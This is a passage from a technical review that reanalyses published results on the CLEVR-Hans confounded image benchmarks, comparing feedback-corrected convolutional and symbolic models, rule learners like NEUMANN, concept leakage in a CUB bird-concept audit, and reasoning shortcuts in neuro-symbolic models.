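| Dataset | Model | Feedback | Validation | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | Convolutional | none | 99.6 | 70.3 ± 0.3 | 29.2 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | Convolutional | object outlines | 99.7 | 70.8 ± 0.4 | 28.9 |
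| CLEVR-Hans3 | Symbolic | none | 98.6 | 81.7 ± 3.1 | 16.8 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | Symbolic | true rules | 100.0 | 91.3 ± 3.1 | 8.7 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | Convolutional | none | 96.1 | 84.5 ± 1.0 | 11.6 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | Convolutional | object outlines | 96.1 | 89.3 ± 0.3 | 6.8 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | Symbolic | none | 96.9 | 91.0 ± 0.9 | 5.9 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | Symbolic | true rules | 98.8 | 95.0 ± 0.5 | 3.8 |

On CLEVR-Hans3, correcting the convolutional network with the outlines moved its heat maps more clearly onto the relevant objects but raised test accuracy by less than half a point. This is expected, because a network that focuses on the cube can still use its colour. Feedback in attribute form, which carried as much information or somewhat more, raised the symbolic model's accuracy by 9.6 points.

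The results on CLEVR-Hans7 fit this explanation less well. Outlines raised the convolutional network's accuracy by 4.8 points, while attribute masks raised the symbolic model's by 4.0. The symbolic model had less room to improve, and feedback removed 44% of its test errors, compared with 31% for the convolutional network. Still, pixel feedback clearly helped, even though all the confounders in this dataset are inseparable.

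### How outlines helped on seven classes

Confusion matrices, which show how often a model assigns images of one class to each of the others, reveal where the gain came from. These are the shares of test images that each model classified correctly, in per cent:

| Class | Convolutional | With outlines | Symbolic | With true rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CLEVR-Hans3** | | | | |
| 1 (grey cube) | 12 | 12 | 72 | 84 |
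| 2 (metal sphere) | 97 | 99 | 92 | 99 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| **CLEVR-Hans7** | | | | |
| 1 (grey cube) | 43 | 73 | 78 | 88 |
| 2 (metal sphere) | 88 | 88 | 92 | 93 |
| 3 (small cyan cube) | 87 | 84 | 78 | 92 |
| 4 | 91 | 92 | 96 | 97 |
| 5 | 94 | 93 | 90 | 94 |
| 6 | 95 | 96 | 96 | 99 |
| 7 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 100 |

Almost all of the convolutional network's improvement on CLEVR-Hans7 came from class 1, which rose from 43% to 73%. That 30-point rise in one of seven classes adds 4.3 points to the average. The other confounded classes did not benefit, and class 3 got slightly worse.

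Stammer and colleagues describe the effect of visual feedback as marginal and do not discuss this rise. A possible explanation is that the rule for class 1 involves two objects, only one of which is confounded. The outlines cover the large cylinder as well as the cube. If they led the network to rely more on the cylinder, a red cube would do less damage to its prediction. A mask can shift weight from the cube to another object even though it can't separate the cube's grey colour from its shape.

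The same outlines had no effect on class 1 of CLEVR-Hans3, where the network still assigned 72% of the images to class 2. This may be because grey is a better predictor among three classes than among seven, which would make the network less likely to learn to use the cylinder, but nobody has tested this. The argument from shared pixels applies to one object at a time, so a pixel mask can still provide useful information when a class rule involves several objects.

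These matrices also need caution because they don't show averages. For class 1 of CLEVR-Hans3, the symbolic model without feedback has 72% in the matrix, but its mean over the five runs was 53.0%, with a standard deviation of 9.6. With that standard deviation, none of the five runs could be much further above the mean, so the matrix must come from an exceptionally good run. On CLEVR-Hans7, the convolutional network's five-run averages rose by about as much as the matrices imply, so its gain doesn't depend on one lucky run.

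### Changes that came with the attribute masks

The main comparison is between the convolutional network with outlines (70.8%) and the symbolic model with attribute feedback (91.3%). These models differ in much more than the kind of mask.

Before receiving any feedback, the symbolic model was already 11.4 points better than the plain convolutional network on CLEVR-Hans3 and 6.5 points better on CLEVR-Hans7. On both datasets, that is more than half of the gap between the convolutional network and the corrected symbolic model. The symbolic model's concept module had also learned from CLEVR's attribute labels, while the convolutional network had only class labels and confounded images. Some of the network's errors may therefore come from missing attribute information, which no pixel mask could supply.

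The attribute mask also specifies which attributes of an object matter, while an outline specifies only which objects do. The effect of this extra information could be isolated by training the symbolic model with masks that mark whole rows, including the cube's colour and material. If the argument is correct, row masks should leave the reliance on grey in place and cell masks should remove it. Stammer and colleagues report neither this test nor a run with arbitrary or incorrect masks, which Friedrich and colleagues later used to check whether an improvement depends on what the user marked.

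Even the comparison within the symbolic model changes more than the feedback. The initial learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, was 0.0001 without feedback and 0.001 with it. The convolutional network had the same settings with and without feedback. A tenfold larger learning rate could change which rule the reasoning module learns, and the 2021 study has no symbolic model trained at the higher rate without feedback. The learning rate alone seems unlikely to close half of the gap, but the 9.6 points reflect both changes.

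Perception errors explain some of the test error that remained after the correction. Stammer and colleagues report near-perfect test accuracy when they gave the reasoning module the true attribute tables instead of the concept module's output, but the technical appendix they cite for this result gives no figure. Perception errors alone would probably have lowered validation accuracy too, and that was 100%. The reasoning module may have kept some preference for large grey objects, which would let it recognise a validation image even when the concept module misread a cube's shape. That preference would not help with a red cube in the test set.

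### The full rule and the ban on grey

The 91.3% came from feedback that stated the complete class rule, and a user who can state that rule has little need for a learned reasoning module. Hand-written rules by Shindo, Dhami and Kersting reached 98.4% on the same test set. More realistic feedback is the ban "grey never matters", which Stammer and colleagues tested on CLEVR-Hans3 with the gradient penalty.

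| CLEVR-Hans3 test accuracy (%) | Without feedback | "Grey never matters" |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 53.0 ± 9.6 | 83.6 ± 8.4 |
| All classes | 81.7 ± 3.1 | 83.3 ± 6.5 |

A single sentence from the user was enough to improve class 1 by more than 30 points. This is the study's best evidence that an attribute mask can remove an inseparable confounder, because the user said nothing about cubes, cylinders or spheres.

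But the average over all classes hardly moved. Each class makes up a third of the test set, so the mean accuracy of the other two classes follows from the table:

$$\frac{3\times 81.71 - 52.98}{2} = 96.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3\times 83.26 - 83.59}{2} = 83.1 .$$

Classes 2 and 3 together lost 13 points. Stammer and colleagues report a substantial advantage for class 1 and a minor one for the full test set but do not mention this loss. The 1.6-point gain in the overall average is also well within the variation between runs.

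The standard deviations suggest that the ban reduced accuracy much more in some runs than in others. Without feedback, the sum of the three class accuracies had a standard deviation of 9.3 points, about the same as that of class 1 alone. Accuracy on the other two classes may therefore have barely changed from run to run. With the ban, the sum had a standard deviation of 19.4 points and class 1 only 8.4, so the combined accuracy of the other two classes must have had a standard deviation of at least 11 points.

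The ban was correct, so the drop in accuracy must come from the way training enforced it. The model may have moved to the other confounder. If accuracy on class 3 stayed near 100%, accuracy on class 2 must have fallen to about 66%. A model that always requires a metal sphere gets about half of class 2 right, so a fall to 66% would fit a model that relied more on the metal once it could no longer use grey. Khani and Liang found the same kind of shift in their linear example with two spurious features. Alternatively, the penalty may have been too strong and made the model less certain everywhere, as the gradient penalty can. The published figures don't separate the two classes, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

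The ban may have improved class 1 accuracy as much as the full rule did. The published results don't give the mean class 1 accuracy under full-rule feedback, but the overall accuracy of 91.3% means it was at least 74%, the value if the model made no errors on the other classes. It would equal the ban's 83.6% if the other two classes averaged 95.2%. The full rule's main advantage may therefore be that it protects classes 2 and 3 by marking what the model should use instead of grey.

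### What happened to the explanations

Accuracy measures only indirectly whether the model has the right reasons, so Stammer and colleagues also compared the symbolic explanations with the true rules on the test images. For each scene, they summed the absolute differences between the explanation and the correct mask over all cells, so lower is better. They reported the total and the part from cells the rule marks as relevant. The last column shows the rest, which comes from irrelevant cells such as the cube's colour.

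| Dataset | Feedback | All cells | Relevant cells | Irrelevant cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | none | 4.99 | 2.56 | 2.43 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | true rules | 1.37 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | none | 7.26 | 4.55 | 2.71 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | true rules | 3.35 | 2.43 | 0.92 |

The total error fell by 73% on CLEVR-Hans3, and it fell further on irrelevant cells than on relevant ones. Class 1, which has the grey cube, improved least, with a drop of 64% compared with 76% for class 2 and 82% for class 3. Class 1's error on irrelevant cells fell from 3.60 to 1.11. Some of the remaining error may come from the colour grey, but the published numbers are not broken down by attribute.

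These improvements are partly built in, because training minimised the square of the same difference. Measuring them on test images makes the result somewhat more informative, because it shows that the new explanations carry over to scenes with cubes of other colours. A second explanation method, such as the LIME scores that Friedrich and colleagues used on pixel penalties, would have been a better check.

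On CLEVR-Hans7, the model sometimes classified a class accurately even though its explanations had improved little. The explanation error for class 3 fell by only 29%, but the share of its images classified correctly in the confusion matrices rose from 78% to 92%, the largest gain of any class in the symbolic model. For class 5, the error on relevant cells fell only from 7.60 to 6.03, yet the model classified 94% of the images correctly. A model can evidently get most of a class right while its explanation is still far from the rule the user supplied. A user who reads such an explanation can't tell whether the model has learned a different rule or whether scores for single cells poorly describe a rule about numbers and positions.

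## Rule learners that avoid the confounder without feedback

If the reasoning module consists of written rules, the user can read them directly instead of inferring them from scores. Such a module may also not need a penalty. Inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning, searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. *αILP* (Shindo and colleagues, 2023) applied it to CLEVR-Hans images, and *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* introduced a faster successor called NEUMANN. Both systems reportedly reach about 97% test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 without any feedback on explanations, compared with 91.3% for the corrected model of 2021.

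### How the rules are built and weighted

In the notation of these systems, the true rule for class 1 is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{class1}(X) \leftarrow\ & \mathrm{in}(O_1,X),\ \mathrm{size}(O_1,\mathrm{large}),\ \mathrm{shape}(O_1,\mathrm{cube}),\\ & \mathrm{in}(O_2,X),\ \mathrm{size}(O_2,\mathrm{large}),\ \mathrm{shape}(O_2,\mathrm{cylinder}).\end{aligned}$$

Image $X$ belongs to class 1 if it contains a large cube $O_1$ and a large cylinder $O_2$. The confounded rule adds the condition $\mathrm{colour}(O_1,\mathrm{grey})$.

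The concept module supplies a probability for each condition, for example 0.99 that a certain object is a cube. NEUMANN multiplies the probabilities of all the conditions in a rule, and does this for every way of choosing the objects. It then multiplies each result by the weight of its rule and combines them with a smooth version of the maximum:

$$\mathrm{softor}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \gamma \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{x_i/\gamma}.$$

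The smaller $\gamma$ is, the closer this comes to the largest $x_i$. Every step is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the weights.

The system has to find rules before it can weight them. It starts with a very general rule, such as "the image contains an object", and makes it more specific, usually by adding a condition. If the class consists of images with a red cube, the first round might produce "a red object", "a blue object" and "a yellow object", and the red one would fit best. αILP runs each candidate over the data separately and keeps the best few (beam search). NEUMANN scores all the candidates in a single pass over the data. It puts them into one program with equal weights and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight. A candidate scores well if raising its weight would lower the loss. NEUMANN also adds random noise to the scores before it selects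 candidates, so a lower-scoring rule is sometimes kept for the next round.

In the last stage, NEUMANN selects a program from all the rules it has collected. The user sets the number of rules in the program, and for each place in it the system trains a set of weights over the candidate rules. With three candidates and two places, the weights might be (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Combining the two sets gives the candidates weights of about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, so the program consists mainly of the first two rules.

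A person still supplies the attributes, the relations, the starting rule, and "mode declarations", which restrict the form a rule can take. NEUMANN discards any candidate rule that violates these declarations.

### Accuracy with full and partial concept labels

Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026) compared these systems with one of their own in *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning*. Their concept module learns from attribute labels on a small share of the images and from reconstructing the rest, then passes the attributes to a separate logic program. The table gives accuracies on CLEVR-Hans3 in per cent.

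| System | Images with attribute labels | Confounded images | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| αILP | 100% | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| NEUMANN | 100% | 96.7 | 97.4 |
| Tiwari and colleagues, pretrained image features | 1% | 72.8 ± 18.6 | 71.2 ± 18.2 |
| Same | 5% | 98.2 ± 0.4 | 97.0 ± 0.4 |
| Same | 15% | 98.7 ± 0.4 | 98.4 ± 0.6 |
| Tiwari and colleagues, ordinary convolutional network | 15% | 73.9 ± 1.7 | 72.5 ± 0.9 |
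| Same | 75% | 98.3 ± 0.3 | 97.3 ± 0.6 |
| True attributes in place of a concept module | 100% | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Tiwari and colleagues do not say which of the older systems they ran themselves. Their test accuracies for the three 2021 models match the original study exactly, so they almost certainly copied those figures. They report a standard deviation of 0.0 for all three, although the original study reported 3.1 for both symbolic models. The NEUMANN figures match those in another paper from 2025, but that paper lists the 96.7 as validation accuracy, while Tiwari and colleagues list it as training accuracy. The αILP figure is probably copied too. The runs with partial labels and with true attributes are new.

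The 15% amounts to 1,350 labelled images, far fewer than the 70,000 used to train the concept module in 2021. But this reduction depends on DINOv2, a large image network pretrained without labels. With an ordinary convolutional network, the same 1,350 images gave only 72.5% accuracy. Accuracy on the confounded images was just as low, so the errors came from poor perception, not the confounder.

The run with true attributes is the most informative because it removes perception errors. If the program had to learn its rules from the confounded tables, it learned rules without grey even though nothing in the tables favoured them. But Tiwari and colleagues describe the reasoning step both as rule induction and as a frozen solver, and their main paper doesn't print the CLEVR-Hans rules. If someone supplied the true rules, 100% would be no surprise. On CLEVR-Hans7, the same setup reached 94.2% in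 training and 93.6% on test. The rules therefore didn't cover every class correctly even with perfect attributes, though the small gap between training and test suggests that confounders were not the main problem.

Tiwari and colleagues attribute the small gaps to training perception and reasoning separately, which stops class errors from pushing the concept module to blend colour with shape. This can't be the whole explanation, because rounding also kept class errors out of the concept module in the 2021 model, and its reasoning module still learned to rely on grey despite a nearly perfect attribute table. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* reran that model and got 98.9% on validation and 82.4% on test, close to the original result.

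### Arguments, agents and a language model

Three studies from 2025 tried other kinds of reasoning on CLEVR-Hans3. The table shows their own methods' accuracies in per cent.

| Reasoning method | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Argumentation over stored cases | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Collaborating agents, best version | 82.0 | 55.3 |
| Language model with rule search | 88.4 | 81.9 |

The argumentation system stores representative training scenes as cases. A more detailed case overrules a less detailed one with a different label. For example, a stored scene with a large cylinder may count against class 1, but a stored scene of class 1 with a large cylinder and a large cube overrules it. Before comparing cases, the system merges attributes into combined features such as "small metal cube" and "small sphere", and tuning determines which combinations to keep. If it keeps "small sphere" without the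 material, the system can't use the metal confounder of class 2, which a user would otherwise have to correct. The system has almost no accuracy gap between the two sets, but it misclassifies a quarter of the images in both, so the small gap is weak evidence that its rules are right.

Teoh, Glocker and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration*, trained two agents that take turns selecting slots until both predict the same class with more than 70% confidence. The slots have no attribute labels, so the agents can choose an object but can't separate its colour from its shape. Test accuracy was about 27 points below validation accuracy. Teoh and colleagues attribute the gap to slots that mix colour, size and shape, which would support using attribute tables. But their baseline, a simple classifier on slots of the same general kind, scored 87.9%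 on validation and 88.8% on test. Mixed slots alone therefore can't explain the gap, and the way the agents select and combine slots must matter too.

In *Abductive Logical Rule Induction by Bridging Inductive Logic Programming and Multimodal Large Language Models*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a model that processes text and images to list the facts in a small group of images and propose rules. A program discards the content of these rules but keeps their shape, for example "one object with two properties and another with two properties". Metagol, a rule search program, then looks for a rule of that shape that fits the facts. For each class, the researchers sampled 300 images, split them into 60 groups of five and kept the most common rule. This vote removes occasional misreadings but can't remove a confounder, because the large cube is grey in every group.

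The allowed rule shapes strongly affected the result. When Peng and colleagues replaced Metagol with Popper, which restricts rules in a different way, test accuracy fell from 81.9% to 46.7%. They also attribute NEUMANN's success partly to "carefully designed symbolic background knowledge" and a concept module pretrained on CLEVR. They list NEUMANN at 68.2% without that pretraining.

These numbers can't be put into one ranking. Plain convolutional networks scored 48.7% on the CLEVR-Hans3 test set in the argumentation study and 60.9% in the agent study, compared with 70.3% in 2021. In the argumentation study the network reached only 59.0% on validation, so it had not learned even the confounded task. Simple classifiers on slots differ more, scoring 53.0% in the argumentation study and 88.8% in the agent study. The agents worked with images of 64 or 128 pixels a side, while the convolutional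 network they were compared with used images of 224 pixels a side. Peng and colleagues had the language model decide whether each test image fitted a rule, so a correct rule could still produce a wrong answer. Comparisons within each study are safer, but the meaning of a gap still depends on whether it is measured from training or validation accuracy.

### Why "large cube" beats "large grey cube"

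On the confounded images, the rule with grey and the rule without it give the same answers. Something other than the labels has to decide between them. A learner could do this openly by choosing the rule $r$ that minimises

$$\text{errors}(r) + \mu\,|r|,$$

where $|r|$ is the number of conditions. With equal errors, any positive $\mu$ favours the rule without grey.

NEUMANN's loss has no such term, but multiplying probabilities has a similar effect. Suppose the concept module gives every correct attribute a probability of 0.99. On a class 1 training image, the rule with four attribute conditions has a value of $0.99^4 = 0.961$, and the rule that adds grey has a value of $0.99^5 = 0.951$. The cross-entropy is 0.040 for the short rule and 0.050 for the long one. Images from other classes can favor the long rule. If one contains a large red cube and a small cylinder that the concept module gives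 a 1% probability of being large, the short rule has a value of about 0.01, while the grey condition brings the long rule's value close to zero. With true attributes instead of predicted probabilities, the two rules tie exactly.

The search can also go wrong before it reaches the tie. Suppose that 2,400 of the 6,000 training images outside class 1 contain a large cube, 1,500 contain a large cube and a cylinder of some size, and 480 contain a large grey cube. Adding a cylinder to the rule "a large cube" leaves 1,500 errors, while adding grey leaves 480. A search that keeps only the best candidate would add grey. Later steps only add conditions, so it would end with "a large grey cube and a large cylinder". A search that keeps several candidates would reach "a large cube and a large cylinder", which has no errors, one step after adding the cylinder. The beam width, or NEUMANN's random noise,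 can therefore determine whether the true rule is ever a candidate.

Once the rule without grey is a candidate, the form of the program helps the learner avoid the confounder. A scene belongs to class 1 if any of the program's rules applies, and every scene that satisfies the rule with grey also satisfies the rule without it. If the program contains both rules with reasonable weights, it still assigns a scene to class 1 when the cube is red instead of grey.

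CLEVR-Hans suits this kind of learner because its confounders are all extra conditions on an object that the true rule already mentions. Leaving out the confounder therefore always makes the rule shorter and more general. The way Stammer and colleagues built the data makes a preference for short rules look like resistance to confounders.

### A confounder that is simpler than the true rule

A small change to the data reverses this. Keep the grey cube in class 1, and also remove every grey object from the training and validation images of the other classes. These rules now all fit the confounded data perfectly:

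| Rule | Attribute conditions | Accepts a scene with a large red cube, a large blue cylinder and nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| a grey object | 1 | no |
| a large cube and a large cylinder | 4 | yes |
| a large grey cube and a large cylinder | 5 | no |

A learner that prefers short rules picks "a grey object", which it can find in its first round. Suppose each test scene has six objects, in eight equally common colours. If the colours are independent, a scene contains a grey object with probability $1-(7/8)^6 \approx 55\%$, so the rule assigns more than half of all scenes to class 1, whatever else they contain. A learner that prefers specific rules picks the last rule and rejects the red cube. The true rule is between these two in specificity, so neither preference leads to it. More images from the same source don't help, nor does a perfect concept module.

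The learner needs to be told that grey is irrelevant. A user can say so after seeing the rule, or an expert can leave grey out of the vocabulary beforehand. Either way, the information comes from a person, not from the confounded images. If grey is excluded, the true rule is the shortest one left among the three. New images that break the correlation would also work, but someone would first have to know which correlation to break.

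When the confounder is easier to describe than the class itself, a preference for simple rules makes a learner more likely to rely on the confounder. This is probably closer to what happens outside benchmarks. In the horse photographs, for example, "has a source tag" is a much simpler rule than any description of a horse.

### Editing a rule or penalising a score

If the learned rule is "a large grey cube and a large cylinder", the user can delete "grey". The change applies immediately to every scene and requires no penalty weight. It also leaves the rules for the other classes unchanged, whereas the 2021 penalty on grey came with a loss of about 13 points on classes 2 and 3. These rules contain only positive conditions, so they can't encode grey indirectly by excluding the other seven colours.

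An edit is also easy to check. Deleting a condition can only make a rule match more scenes, so the user can run the new rule on the training images and look at the added matches. Without "grey", the class 1 rule should add almost nothing. Without "blue", the class 3 rule would accept any large sphere together with a small yellow one, and would start to match images from classes 1 and 2. This check can reveal that a necessary condition was removed, but it can't confirm that grey was irrelevant, because both versions of the class 1 rule fit the training data.

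Deleting "grey" from the learned rule is not enough in the modified dataset. If the whole rule is "a grey object", the deletion leaves "an object", which is true of every scene. The user has to forbid grey and start a new search. In a rule learner, forbidding grey means removing one value from the vocabulary, much like deleting a column of the attribute table. If several rules in the program mention grey, editing by hand means finding and changing all of them.

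Unlike rule editing, the penalty works on any differentiable reasoning module, including the Set Transformer, which has no rules to edit. It can also discourage an attribute without banning it. A rule learner needs a vocabulary that can express the true rule, and adding relations and counts makes the search much larger. Tiwari and colleagues' comparison includes no edited rules, so the case for editing is based on how the rules work, not on a measured gain. Both the penalty and rule editing assume that the column called "grey" really records grey.

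## When an attribute does not mean what its name says

Penalising, deleting, randomising and editing the grey column all depend on two conditions. The grey cell has to record whether an object is grey, and the cells that the user leaves alone must not reveal it. Let $c$ be an object's true colour, let $b$ stand for its shape, size and material, and let $\hat z_b$ be the cells that record these. The conditions are then

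$$\hat z_{\text{grey}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c = \text{grey},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(\hat z_b \mid b, c) = p(\hat z_b \mid b).$$

Under the second condition, a grey cube and a red cube of the same size and material get their shape, size and material scores from the same distribution. Concept accuracy, the usual check on a concept module, isn't enough to confirm this, because a module can classify every shape correctly and still give grey cubes slightly higher shape scores than red ones.

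### Colour in the shape score

Concept leakage is information in a concept's score about something other than that concept. Suppose the concept module gives grey cubes a score of 0.98 in the "cube" cell, cubes of other colours 0.92, and other shapes 0.05. A reasoning module that obeys "ignore colour" has a weight of zero on every colour cell, but it can still compute

$$\hat y = \sigma\big(100\,(x_{\text{cube}} - 0.95)\big).$$

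| Object | "Cube" score | Prediction | Rounded score | Prediction after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey cube | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Red cube | 0.92 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Sphere | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

The gradient penalty on the colour cells is zero, and integrated gradients give all the credit to the "cube" cell. The user therefore sees the explanation they asked for, while the model still separates grey cubes from red ones. Standard regularisation discourages a weight of 100, but three consecutive layers with weights of about 4.6 have the same effect.

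Rounding prevents this leak because it gives both cubes the same score. In the 2021 model, only the material cells could still leak this way, if they stayed continuous.

But rounding can also enlarge a leak. Suppose rubber cubes get a "metal" score of 0.53 if they are grey and 0.41 if they are not. After rounding, every grey cube counts as metal, but only half of the other cubes do. If shapes, colours and materials are equally common, grey rubber cubes make up one object in 48, so the material column is still right for 98% of objects. The reasoning module can still use a zero in a cube's "metal" cell to rule out grey.

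Several cells can also carry information together, even after rounding. Eight binary cells have 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 classes a unique code. If classification errors are used to train the concept module, they may push it towards such a code. The 2021 concept module was safer in this respect because it learned only from attribute labels.

### An audit of bird concepts

Leakage matters more on photographs, where concepts are harder to recognise and the labels are less reliable. The standard test is CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Researchers use it to test concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts from the image and then a class from the concepts, much like the 2021 model but usually without representing objects separately. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes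 From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of these models' accuracy comes from the concepts.

The usual version of CUB has 112 concepts and gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote. If most photographs of a species show a red wing, all of them are labelled "red wing", even those in which the wing is hidden. These species-level labels match the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A model can also score perfectly on them by recognising the species and looking up its list of concepts.

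To find out where the class information was, Saralajew and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the species from a model's concept scores alone. They tested an ordinary concept bottleneck model and a concept embedding model, which calculates a score for each concept and also passes a vector for each concept to its own classifier. The accuracies are in per cent.

| Model | Concept labels | Model's own prediction | From soft scores | From rounded scores |
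|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | per species | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Concept embedding | per species | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | per photograph | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| Concept embedding | per photograph | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |

When each photograph had its own attribute labels, the concept embedding model was 15 points more accurate than its attribute scores could explain. A classifier using the model's internal vectors recovered those 15 points. Penalising the score for "red wing" in such a model would leave the vector for "red wing" unchanged.

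Rounding removed 13 points of class information from the same model's scores but less than one point from either model trained on species labels. This is understandable, since a species' correct rounded concepts already identify it.

Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the annotators' concepts for each photograph, and the best one identified species with 37.5% accuracy. The ordinary bottleneck model's rounded scores reached 52.1%, so they predicted the species better than the annotations they were meant to reproduce. Leakage could explain this, but the model may also have corrected annotation errors, because only one person annotated each photograph. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as a rough reference and not as a ceiling.

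A second set of experiments varied how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. A classifier on the scores identified the species correctly 72% of the time with a standard network that covers most or all of the image, 43% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, and 16% with patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Most of the class information therefore came from outside the small patch, though concept accuracy also dropped, from 95.8% to 90.4% and 76.2%, and the networks differed in more than patch size. Using class errors to train the 33-pixel network's concept scores as well made the scores better at predicting species but worse at predicting the concepts they were named for. Species accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

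Soft scores have a further weakness in ordinary bottleneck models. If $g(x)$ is the feature vector of the image and $w_i$ the weight vector of concept $i$, the score is

$$s_i = w_i\cdot g(x) = \|w_i\|\,\|g(x)\|\cos\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. The length of $g(x)$ enters the score of every concept. If grey objects produced longer feature vectors, the "cube" score could rise for grey cubes without any change in how cube-like they looked. In the model that Saralajew and colleagues examined, the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variance in the scores. Fixing both lengths removed the effect but reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%.

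### Right labels from the wrong concepts

Leaked colour sits in a score that otherwise records the shape correctly. A model can also give correct class labels while its concepts are simply wrong. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview from July 2026, describe this problem for models that combine a neural network with written rules. If the network learns its concepts only from class labels, any concepts that lead to the right labels are acceptable to the training procedure. A reasoning shortcut is a wrong assignment of concepts that still satisfies the rules on the training data. In symbols, let $\beta$ be the rule that turns concepts into labels, and let $\alpha(c)$ be the concepts that the model reports when the true ones are $c$. The model has a reasoning shortcut if

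$$\beta(\alpha(c)) = \beta(c)\ \text{ for every } c \text{ in the training data, but } \alpha(c)\neq c \text{ for some } c.$$

The standard example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two still stops whenever it should. The confusion becomes dangerous when the rule changes, for instance if an emergency allows the car to pass a red light as long as no pedestrian is in the way.

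| In the street | Concepts the network reports | Correct action in normal driving | Network's action in normal driving | Correct action in an emergency | Network's action in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing | go | go | go | go |
| Red light | pedestrian | stop | stop | go | stop |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop | stop | stop | go |
| Both | both | stop | stop | stop | stop |

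In normal driving, the labels alone don't determine which concepts a model learns. The model must predict no concepts for an empty street, but it can predict "pedestrian", "red light" or both for each of the other three situations. So $3^3 = 27$ assignments of concepts to situations give perfect labels, and only one of them is correct.

According to Marconato and colleagues, whether shortcuts exist depends on the rules, the coverage of the training data, the networks that training can choose from and the loss. The example shows the effect of the first two. If the training data contain no scene with both a pedestrian and a red light, the network can report anything for such scenes, and the number of assignments rises from 27 to 36. If the same network also has to learn the emergency rule, it must report pedestrians correctly in every scene, and only 4 assignments remain. Training on several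 tasks is one of the remedies in the overview. Others include editing the rules, comparing objects with stored prototypes, rewarding the model for staying uncertain between concepts that the labels can't separate, and contrastive learning, which trains a network on which inputs belong together. Labelling the concepts directly also helps. A single labelled scene with only a pedestrian would cut the 27 assignments to 9. Marconato and colleagues conclude that finding good remedies that don't need much annotation is still an open problem.

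The 2021 concept module avoided these shortcuts because it was trained with a label for every attribute. But suppose someone wrote the true CLEVR-Hans3 rules into the reasoning module and trained the concept module on class labels alone. The concept module could then call every large cube a cylinder and every large cylinder a cube. The predicted classes would all still be correct, because the only rule about these objects requires one of each. A user who marked the colour of the large "cube" as irrelevant would then be penalising the model for using the colour of the real cylinder.

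A concept module could also learn the confounder. The large cube of class 1 is always grey in training, so the module might give a high "cube" score only to large cubes that are grey. The reasoning module would then contain the true rule and make no use of the colour cells, but it would still reject every red cube in the test set. No mask over the attribute table could correct this, because the mistake happens before the table exists.

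### Permitted attributes that go with the forbidden one

Even a perfect attribute table doesn't ensure that a ban works, because a permitted attribute may be correlated with the forbidden one. Take two equally common classes in which grey always matches the label during training and metal matches it in 90% of scenes. The true feature also decides the label, but the concept module misreads it in one scene out of five. Assume that the mismatches are independent. Once the user has forbidden grey, a model that weighs its evidence correctly adds up the log odds

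$$\log\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 2.20 \ \text{ for metal} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.39 \ \text{ for the true feature.}$$

When the two disagree, the model always follows metal. It gets 90% of the training scenes right, but only 50% of test scenes in which metal no longer correlates with the label. A model that also ignored metal would get 80% right in both, so validation scenes that resemble the training scenes would again give the higher score to the model that relies on metal.

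The user can also forbid metal, but this helps only if metal isn't needed elsewhere, and it is needed for the small cube in class 2. CLEVR-Hans hardly tests such cases because, apart from the class rules, an object's colour doesn't predict its material, whereas the attributes of real objects are often correlated.

In the bird audit, Saralajew and colleagues found a related substitution in the concept scores. They took the model limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels and located the patch that produced each concept's highest score. With species-level labels, this patch was close to the right part of the bird for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model predicted wing, body and tail concepts mainly from the head, because the head is a good clue to the species, and the species determines all the concept labels.

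Blurring the relevant part confirmed this. The scores for head concepts fell by 0.755 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the scores for other parts fell by only 0.135. In the concept embedding model, blurring changed scores by only 0.034 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, even though it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The audit didn't test corrections by users, but a penalty on "red wing" in such a model would partly penalize its use of the head.

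### Confounders with no column

A confounder with no column of its own, such as the source tag in the horse photographs, can still affect the prediction through the values in other columns. For example, the concept module may have learned to score "rider" higher when the tag is present. An explanation would then list "rider", and a user who knows that riders often accompany horses might see nothing wrong.

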